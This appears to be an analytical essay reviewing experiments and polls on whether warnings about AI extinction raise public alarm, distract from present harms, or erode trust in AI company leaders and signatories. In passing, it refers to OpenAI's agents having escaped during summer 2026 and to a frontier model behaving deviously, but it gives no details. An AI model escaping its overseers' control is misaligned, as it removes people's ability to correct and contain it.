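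YouGov's April 2023 wording experiment on the six-month pause came closest to testing whether the name on a warning affects belief. Support was four points higher when the question cited the technology leaders who had signed the Pause letter, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. YouGov also measured support for a policy, not belief in the danger, and a respondent can defer to the signatories on a pause while still thinking extinction far-fetched.

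Reliably detecting a four-point effect would take about 2,400 people per version. Testing four versions would therefore take nearly 10,000 people: the statement alone, the statement with scientists added, with celebrities and clergy added, and with all of them added. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about that many people across five countries in 2025, so a campaign group could afford the test.

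## What warnings do to public alarm

Researchers have tested the effect of warnings about AI more thoroughly than the effect of who signs them. People tend to rate the danger somewhat higher after reading or hearing that AI could end humanity, and the increase seems to be largest among people new to the subject. But the main studies measured opinion immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the alarm lasts.

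### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

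Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

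Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that this "capability" question could mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and what its impact would be if it happened.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% cutoff about three of those would appear significant by chance.

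| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
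| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more dangerous. An effect of 0.25 on the five-point scale is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their answers. On the ten-point scale, the effect was smaller relative to the range, and after the adjustment it could easily be due to chance. However, five headlines are very little exposure compared with months of news coverage.

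The researchers describe the result as a rise in concern about catastrophic risks. But belief that AI is capable of causing catastrophes is what clearly rose, and people can hold that belief without being worried.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than their current products.

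*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the objection premise by premise. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms today. Testing the objection therefore means testing two claims, one about how people think and one about what institutions do.

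Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the first claim. Existential headlines never clearly lowered any rating of immediate harms, and in February they raised one. Only the 0.42-point drop in May looks like distraction, and it just missed significance after the adjustment. The June experiment used the same question with more people and found a small rise.

A small distraction effect could have gone unnoticed in June. An effect of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A drop of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. It is unclear why the May results looked different. Half of the May sample was British, and each person rated only one immediate harm, chosen at random, which makes the data noisier.

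Polling is consistent with this. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens, completed on 2 April, 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov also asked about 15 other harms, and at least 37% were very concerned about each, with 63% very concerned about deepfakes. Three years of extinction warnings had not displaced these worries.

However, survey respondents can rate both dangers a nine without choosing between them, while legislators have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point about the Zurich result. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. Hoes herself was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term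 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

*Examining Popular Arguments* finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from immediate harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside such talk. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since ChatGPT made every kind of AI story more newsworthy, and attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

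*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI normally strengthens the others. The February experiment supports this, since headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of everyday harm, but the June experiment didn't clearly repeat the result. Activists may often argue about whether extinction or everyday harm matters more, but those arguments may not tell us much about how readers respond.

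A different kind of experiment suggests that speculation can widen people's view. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people what harm healthcare AI might do. Some had no story to work from, others read a speculative one, and a third group also discussed theirs interactively. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

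H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. H is zero if everyone names the same type of harm and highest if all types are equally common. 2 to the power H is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. Entropy was 2.329 without a story, 2.927 with one and 3.701 with discussion, which corresponds to about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm. Only the discussion group mentioned political and civic harms. The stories were about medicine, so the experiment doesn't show what an extinction story would do, but it is evidence against the idea that imagining the future inherently narrows attention.

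### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals. Audience questions took up the last 13 minutes.

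The audience at a public event answered the same questions on their phones before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports matched answers from 89 people. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

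| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing before.)

We would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves changed people's views, since people who already knew them had had time to adjust. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. But newcomers may just be easier for any speaker to sway, in either direction. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could be chance.

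The point estimates are rough. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used each range's midpoint, so a change from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points. The researchers also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes the answers higher than an ordinary forecast.

Self-selection limits who the result applies to. These people chose to spend an evening on a talk with an alarming title, and even beforehand they gave far higher estimates than AI researchers do. Self-selection alone doesn't explain the rise, because the same 89 people answered both surveys. Dropout might explain it, since another 40 people answered only the first survey, and any who left unconvinced are missing from the comparison.

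The missing control group is a bigger problem, because without one the cause of the rise is unclear. Careless answering alone should have moved answers up and down about equally often, and the chance of at least 29 out of 35 changes going up would then be about one in 17,000. So something pushed the answers up, possibly the arguments, or possibly politeness towards a speaker who had just spent an hour making his case. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to be polite but doesn't remove it. A second audience polled before and after a lecture on another subject would have helped, and so would a follow-up a month later.

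Soares also co-wrote the paper with Kestin, so the speaker and the moderator were assessing their own event. Soares heads an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, which gives him an interest in showing that his case persuades people. The paper discloses who did what and lists most of the weaknesses above, but it would still be useful for someone else to repeat the exercise.

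Such shifts may not last. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment at Yale, about half of the opinion change produced by trusted sources had disappeared after four weeks. The share of Americans who tell YouGov they are concerned about AI ending the human race has changed little since 2023. It was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November, dipped in 2024, and was back at 45% in spring 2026. The share who were *very* concerned was 19% in April 2023 and 18% in both November 2023 and spring 2026. The CAIS statement and the Superintelligence Statement both came out between the first and last of these polls. They didn't leave the public visibly more worried, though concern might have fallen without them.

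### The events of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that his posts drew more than 100 million views, though one person can account for many of them. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes what followed. The next day, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, which he put at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump, asked about extinction, said he had no concerns.

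People noticed the warnings. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* describes parents questioning Congressman Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game, and a pastor in Miami taking questions about AI at Bible study. One of the pastor's worship leaders told him the subject felt different because it was "everywhere in the press now". This is close to the common knowledge the organisers of the public statements hoped to create.

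Whether people became more afraid is harder to establish than the coverage suggested. SmarterArticles says that belief in the danger "rose on cue" and cites Politico's 63%. But Politico's question had no earlier reading. Two series do repeat their wording:

| Question | Earlier reading | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
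| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Quinnipiac University Poll was better timed but covered only daily life. YouGov asked the right question, but its earlier reading is from 2023, so the 19-point rise among liberals could have happened in a week or built up slowly since then.

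YouGov's spring poll doesn't settle whether liberals had already become more worried by April. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise adds only about five points to the national figure, and the poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. The national figure might not clearly show such a rise, especially if other groups had become a little less worried.

YouGov did find rising concern in a poll of 18–21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The rise and the partisan gap both fit the idea that once politicians have taken positions on a warning, it alarms mainly one side, even if it reaches everybody. Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence days before Coxon resigned, and Trump was soon calling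 fears of extinction a hoax. YouGov also reported rising worry in Britain, where the parties had not divided in this way (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

Opinion was already souring before any of this. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. So even a clean before-and-after rise would overstate what the warnings did. One would have to subtract the change that was coming anyway:

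effect of the warnings = (after − before) − change expected without them

The last term is a guess, and the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer makes it hard to estimate. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts pointed to the incidents already on record and wanted tighter oversight rather than panic. A vice president at the cybersecurity firm Quest Software said the posts by Anthropic staff and a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had both changed what his customers worried about.

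Most participants in Engagious's summer focus groups had not heard about the escaped agents, so the incident alone could not have alarmed them. Coxon's resignation may have brought the incident to the attention of people who had missed it, or the incident may equally have made his warning believable. Soares had been giving much the same warning for years and remarked that the message "never broke containment until now". My guess is that both happened, but polls taken weeks apart can't show how much each contributed.

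A pollster who happened to be interviewing people just before and after the resignation on 8 September could better isolate its effect. People interviewed on the 7th and the 9th had lived through the same summer, including the July incident, so a sudden gap between the two groups would point to the resignation.

### What alarmed people do

In an Opinium poll for the British radio station LBC, published as *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one adult in four said they had stopped using AI or cut down because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. The great majority of those who reported a change had cut down rather than stopped. People are unreliable when reporting their own habits, and they are more likely to agree with a reason for a change when it is included in the question. Usage records from before and after September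 would be better evidence.

Over the longer term, AI use has risen. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use one every day. Even people who fear later systems have little reason to stop, because one person giving up a chatbot loses something useful every day and has almost no effect on the risk of extinction. People who worry about climate change have little reason to give up driving for much the same reason.

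At work, alarm seems to have led to practical steps. Erez Kaminski, whose company Ketryx sells compliance software to medical device makers, said about half his customers brought up anxieties about AI in calls that week. His staff decided to review all their risk-management systems. They had in mind present dangers, an injection of the wrong drug or a hacked database, so here too the talk of extinction doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from them.

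Protest has been small. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. The march took place six months before the September warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them, though a SmarterArticles essay presents it as the best measure of the gap between what people believe and what they do. The essay also notes that AI was missing from the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. Gallup chose those categories, so AI's absence is weak evidence of what the public would have named.

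Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in 2025 that campaigns centred on extinction produced no sustained mobilisation. Autumn 2026 is the best chance so far to test whether that still holds, but one autumn is too short to establish whether involvement lasts.

Fatalism would be a worse outcome than indifference, because a person who thinks everybody is going to die and nothing can prevent it has no reason to sign anything. The Harvard audience didn't become fatalistic. As their estimates of the danger rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But agreeing takes no effort, and these people had come out on a weekday evening to hear about the subject. The quarter of American voters who expect extinction and don't rank AI among their top issues could include many fatalists. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether people think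 anything can still be done.

There is baseline data on public anxiety about AI, but little else. In YouGov's spring poll, which let people pick several feelings, 23% of Americans said they felt scared about advances in AI, 14% overwhelmed, 54% cautious and 31% curious. Women were more likely than men to say they were scared (27% to 19%). None of these figures is specific to extinction, and feeling scared when a pollster raises the subject is much milder than lasting distress. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about their feelings towards AI and invited them to sign a petition for responsible development. Their article concentrates on the ratings of risk and gives less attention to these two outcomes, which bear most directly on distress and action.

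People who voice alarm can also seem odd to their friends. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent her friends a television interview with Coxon to persuade them to rely less on AI. A few agreed with her, but she told the reporter that others "think I'm the weird friend".

In 2026 someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An attack on the head of an AI company is not in itself evidence that warnings about extinction lead to violence, because people have many other grievances against such companies, such as lost jobs and the deaths of teenagers, and some attackers have no coherent grievance. Even if an attacker named the warnings as the reason, that would show how one person responded to a message that millions heard without hurting anyone. It would still matter to those who issue the warnings, because even a very rare response can do serious harm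 when the audience is that large.

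## How warnings and signature lists can lower trust

About three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about as many are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Warnings about this threat may have lowered trust in the people who issue them, but the evidence is mostly indirect, and it covers company heads much better than it covers scientists or campaigners.

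### Trust in company leaders

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", and 3% trusted them a lot.

In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine named technology leaders. According to Wilkins' *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026), the question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and most respondents distrusted all nine. The table combines Wilkins' figures with those in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. The last column shows positive views minus negative ones in a May poll of 1,566 registered voters, reported in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026).

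| Leader | Company | Warning signed in 2023 | Distrust, ages 18–34 | Net rating, voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp | Palantir | None | 81% | – |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | None | 79% | – |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | CAIS statement | 76% | −33 |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | None | 74% | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | None | 71% | −66 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | Pause letter | 70% | – |
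| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | None | About 70% | – |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | CAIS statement | 69% | −51 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | None | 65% | −3 |

Distrust averages 72% for the three men who signed a warning and 73% for the other six, which suggests that warnings aren't the main cause of the distrust. But nine people is a small sample, and some of those who didn't sign have also said alarming things. Karp, for example, has warned of extreme social disruption.

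The figures for individuals are also less reliable than they look. Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, so Generation Lab apparently didn't let people say they had never heard of him. When the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026) offered "no opinion" as an answer, 44% chose it for Altman and 18% for Zuckerberg. Among the 1,000 respondents who had a view of Altman, 47% were favourable, compared with the 31% of young adults who trusted him on AI. People can like Altman without trusting him with a dangerous technology, but some of the 69% who "distrust" him probably don't know who he is.

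A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This is weak evidence that people doubt what the leaders say, because a person who believed all of Amodei's warnings would also have to agree that the companies hadn't done enough. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a single question from 13 November, is broader and covers honesty as well as conduct. But none of these pollsters asked whether people believe company leaders when they say AI is dangerous.

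Most of the distrust predated the events of 2026. In November 2025, 70% of likely voters distrusted AI companies to prioritize safety enough and 12% trusted them, according to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). Demand Progress campaigns on the issue, but its result is close to Quinnipiac's.

### Trust in scientists, campaigners and government

AI scientists are trusted more than company heads, though the survey questions differ too much for an exact comparison. In the surveys by Walter and colleagues, AI scientists were rated well below scientists in general on trustworthiness. Their rating was almost the same in 2025 as in 2024, so another year of public warnings had little effect on it.

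No pollster seems to have asked how much people trust the groups that organise the statements. Critics could use funding and paid publicity to discredit these groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the wider AI safety movement, and that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Paying for publicity is normal for a campaign, but a viewer who learns about the sponsorship afterwards may feel manipulated.

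Many voters don't trust government to handle AI either. In a poll by Veleonis, a consultancy that advises companies on public opinion, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation of AI, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, so at least 41% held both views. When Veleonis asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% named none or weren't sure. Some voters may accept that AI is dangerous but have nobody in mind they would trust to deal with it.

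### Warning about AI while building it

Altman and Amodei signed the CAIS statement and then kept building more powerful AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that such founders now seem baffled when people believe their warnings. Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet*, a conservative column, cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and compares the situation to Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun ask for trust.

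A company head who warns that AI could cause extinction but keeps building it can lose listeners' trust. They may conclude that he is dishonest if he doesn't believe the warning, or reckless if he does.

The usual defence, which Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) attributes to Amodei, is that someone else would build the same thing with less care. This is coherent, since a government can sincerely want all countries to give up nuclear weapons and still refuse to give up its own first. But a careless company can use the same defence, so it doesn't help the public tell which companies are careful. A better test is whether the speaker supports binding rules that would cost their own company money. Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development partly passes that test.

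Warnings from company heads failed to convince conservatives in focus groups run by Engagious. This is the nearest thing to evidence that these leaders have lost credibility on the subject, but Engagious measured how convincing the arguments were and never asked participants whether a warning had changed their trust in the person giving it. Participants also supported all six safety policies described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the company heads' failure to persuade didn't turn people against regulation.

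### The charge that warnings are advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, which is a stronger accusation than hypocrisy. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into a technology whose business model is still speculative. He argues that they will get their money back only if people use AI in almost everything they do, and that people will do so only if they think it is extraordinarily capable. Warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that capable. As he puts it, an AI that can do that "can surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

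Serazio says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. This makes the charge hard to answer, because a researcher can prove she is sincere and still be helping to raise her employer's share price.

Axios adds that a frightening product makes the few companies able to build it look indispensable. If AI is dangerous, customers and governments will want it from a company that takes the danger seriously, and Anthropic presents itself as that company. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told a panel that the warnings were partly fundraising, partly a way for companies to justify their existence, and a little bit ego.

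Philip Ball, a British science writer, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry's influence extends beyond sales to the terms of the whole debate. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10%, interviewers asked other people in the field whether that number was reasonable, but few asked why building AI models would qualify anyone to estimate it. In Ball's view, technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and those men may now believe it. On this account, critics who argue that the true figure is 1% have accepted the industry's way of looking at AI.

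These arguments could hold even if no one is conspiring or lying. Sincere people issue warnings, the warnings make their companies look powerful, and reporters then go back to the same people to ask what should happen next.

### What the marketing charge gets wrong

The charge that the warnings are marketing explains who could benefit from them, but nobody has shown that those people do. Investors may have backed Anthropic for its sales growth and ignored its views on extinction. The warnings also seem to have failed as consumer advertising. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI by 2028.

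Leaders of many large technology companies have played down the danger of AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level general ability. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called fears of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models and has profited more from the AI boom than almost any other company, compared AI to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were good for sales, these three would probably have less reason to dismiss it.

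The reply works better against Ball than against Serazio. Ball says that "the AI industry" imposed the story, and much of the industry clearly didn't. But Microsoft and Amazon were already rich and had products to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies that needed enormous sums, so they had more reason to make extraordinary claims. Altman's record complicates this explanation. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI was far larger and needed far more money, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct".

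Companies outside the AI business seldom talk about AI's dangers either. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares expert assessments of AI risks with the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changed. Of the 100 largest companies, 35% acknowledged that risk, as did an estimated 16% of the 1,000 largest. Most of these companies aren't trying to sell AI, so their silence is little evidence of why an AI laboratory would warn people.

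Some of the people who warned about AI gave up their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Former employees may still have a financial interest if they own shares, but resigning is hard to explain as a way to promote the company. Ball can answer that a sincere believer may have absorbed the industry's myth. That is possible, so a resignation is good evidence that the person is honest but much weaker evidence that the warning is correct.

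A warning can also be both self-serving and true, as Serazio himself accepts, so the marketing charge gives people no reason to think that the danger is small. A locksmith makes money when people worry about burglars, but burglars do exist, and the sensible response to his sales talk is to check the crime figures. Similarly, people who distrust company heads can give their warnings less weight and look to university researchers, or to incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

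### False names and famous ones

False names, like those that pranksters added to the Pause letter, have little effect on the signature count, but they can lower trust because of how people find out about them. If 10 of 1,000 names are false, the other 990 people still signed, and a reader who checks ten names at random has about a 10% chance of finding a false one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A critic who wants to embarrass the organisers, however, will search for the most ridiculous name and publish it, and thousands of people who never looked at the list will hear about only that name.

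Nobody seems to have tested how much false names hurt an AI statement, but there is good evidence from research on climate change. The Oregon Petition is a real list of more than 31,000 people with science degrees who deny there is evidence that catastrophic warming is coming. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested it on 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, both before and after reading some material.

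| What people read between the two estimates | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| A chart showing 97% agreement | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The chart, a general warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The chart, the general warning, details of the petition's flaws, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the chart's entire effect, even though the chart was accurate and the petition was misleading. People who got the detailed version of the warning learned that the signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% had a background in climate science. This version preserved about two thirds of the chart's effect and worked about six points better than the general warning alone.

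Those six points can't all be due to the false names, because people in that group also had more to read and learned that most of the real signatories were unqualified. The researchers also measured beliefs about scientific agreement, not trust in the petition's organisers. Another experiment, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, used the same petition with 392 Americans and likewise concluded that exposing a misleading technique reduces its influence.

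The petition's success and its weakness both matter to organisers of AI statements. A long list of names can persuade people, but a critic who shares a few embarrassing facts about the list before people see it can undo much of that effect. Such a critic could point to the two very different totals that the Future of Life Institute has published for the Superintelligence Statement.

A critic could point out that most of the famous people who signed in 2025 know little about AI. Lack of expertise was a fair objection to the Oregon Petition, which used its signatories as evidence of what scientists think. It is less fair to a bishop, whose signature is mainly a moral judgment, but readers may not make the distinction. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that much of the American public can't name a single living scientist. Someone who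 recognises Prince Harry and Kate Bush but not Hinton or Bengio could reasonably take the Statement for a celebrity campaign and ignore it.

Signatories can also weaken a statement by disavowing part of it. When Bruce Schneier, who signed the CAIS statement, wrote that he didn't believe the part about extinction, readers had reason to wonder how many of the other signatories meant it. Organisers can admit in advance that not every signatory agrees with the whole text, as they did with the Pause letter. That makes a later disavowal less embarrassing, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of agreement. Nobody has measured how disavowals affect the public, and most people probably never hear about them.

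### Predictions that seem to fail

Serazio opens his article with a scene that sounds like autumn 2026, in which a frontier model is behaving deviously and experts are calling for an immediate halt. He then reveals that he is describing March 2023, implying that people have heard such warnings before and the world has survived.

Neither the Pause letter nor the CAIS statement predicted anything by a particular date, so neither has been proven wrong. Coxon came closer to giving a date when he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If humanity is still alive in 2031, many people will consider that a false alarm, even though he wrote "could".

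How much should a safe decade count against someone who warned of extinction? Suppose a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that the right estimate for the decade is a worrier's or a sceptic's, and that the sceptic's is 0.1%. If the worrier said 10%, the reader's confidence in him after a safe decade should be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

which is barely below the 50% she started with. If he said 90%, it should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999), or about 9%. Survival is therefore almost no evidence against Hubinger's "more than 10%", unless he meant much more, and strong evidence against anyone who was nearly certain. People who remember only that "an expert said we would all die" will mark both of them down equally.

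People who warn of extinction are also at an unfair disadvantage, because everyone can see if they are wrong, but nobody will be left to credit them if they are right. A warning that leads to successful precautions can also look like a false alarm.

There is no sign yet that repeated warnings have made people stop listening. After more than three years of them, 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the September 2026 news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

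### Other reasons to distrust AI companies

In August, Common Dreams (2026) reported a post in which Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes go back decades. He didn't think public relations could fix this, though "actually curing cancer" might help.

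This account suits Amodei, because it puts most of the blame on events before Anthropic existed, but there is evidence for it. Fortune (2025) reports that the Harvard Youth Poll of 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 found eroding trust in institutions of all kinds. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 34 which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, and the most common answer was "neither", at 36%. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research in several countries, finds that people with little confidence in national institutions also tend to be sceptical of AI systems.

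General suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because people don't distrust all technology companies equally. In the Veleonis poll, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average of 20 points, but viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by between 20 and 42 points.

Social media may explain part of that difference. Russell Brandom, an editor at TechCrunch, argues that people don't trust technology executives with anything new because of their experience of Facebook. Zuckerberg tells people to be hopeful about AI, but his rating among voters was the worst Veleonis published, at −66. In Britain, 64% of people had an unfavourable view of social media companies and 59% of AI companies, compared with 50% for big technology companies in general, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But Facebook's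 record can't explain everything either, because voters also rated Anthropic negatively, and it has never run a social network.

Fear for jobs is probably more important among young people. In the Generation Lab poll, 45% expected AI to harm their careers and 10% expected it to help. In the Axios poll, 27% thought that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI, which is more than research suggests. Brookings describes other everyday worries among Generation Z that also have little to do with extinction, such as AI making people less creative and weakening their relationships.

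Job fears and the warnings partly overlap, however. Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs. A graduate who distrusts him because of that is reacting to a company head's warning about jobs rather than his warning about extinction.

The best check on all of this is Gallup's repeated question about whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025, with an especially clear fall among young adults. But trust had risen gradually for two years before that, and even in 2026 it was higher than in 2023 or 2024. The rise came in the two years after the CAIS statement, which counts against the view that the statements of 2023 did lasting damage. Gallup's question covers banks and shops as well as AI laboratories, though, so a fall in trust in the laboratories alone could have gone unnoticed.

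### Did the White House Accord restore any trust?

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

No published poll seems to show whether this changed anyone's mind. Reuters/Ipsos finished polling nine days before the signing, and Quinnipiac released its results the day after. YouGov asked about trustworthiness six weeks after the signing, but a single poll can't show a change.

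The Accord may have only a small effect, because it is voluntary and Americans tend to want someone other than the companies in charge. In the Generation Lab poll, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI and 36% wanted an independent expert body, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. A White House ceremony may even lower trust. After Trump held a dinner there for technology leaders in September 2025, 42% of respondents told the Tech Oversight Project that such events let companies exert undue influence on policymakers.

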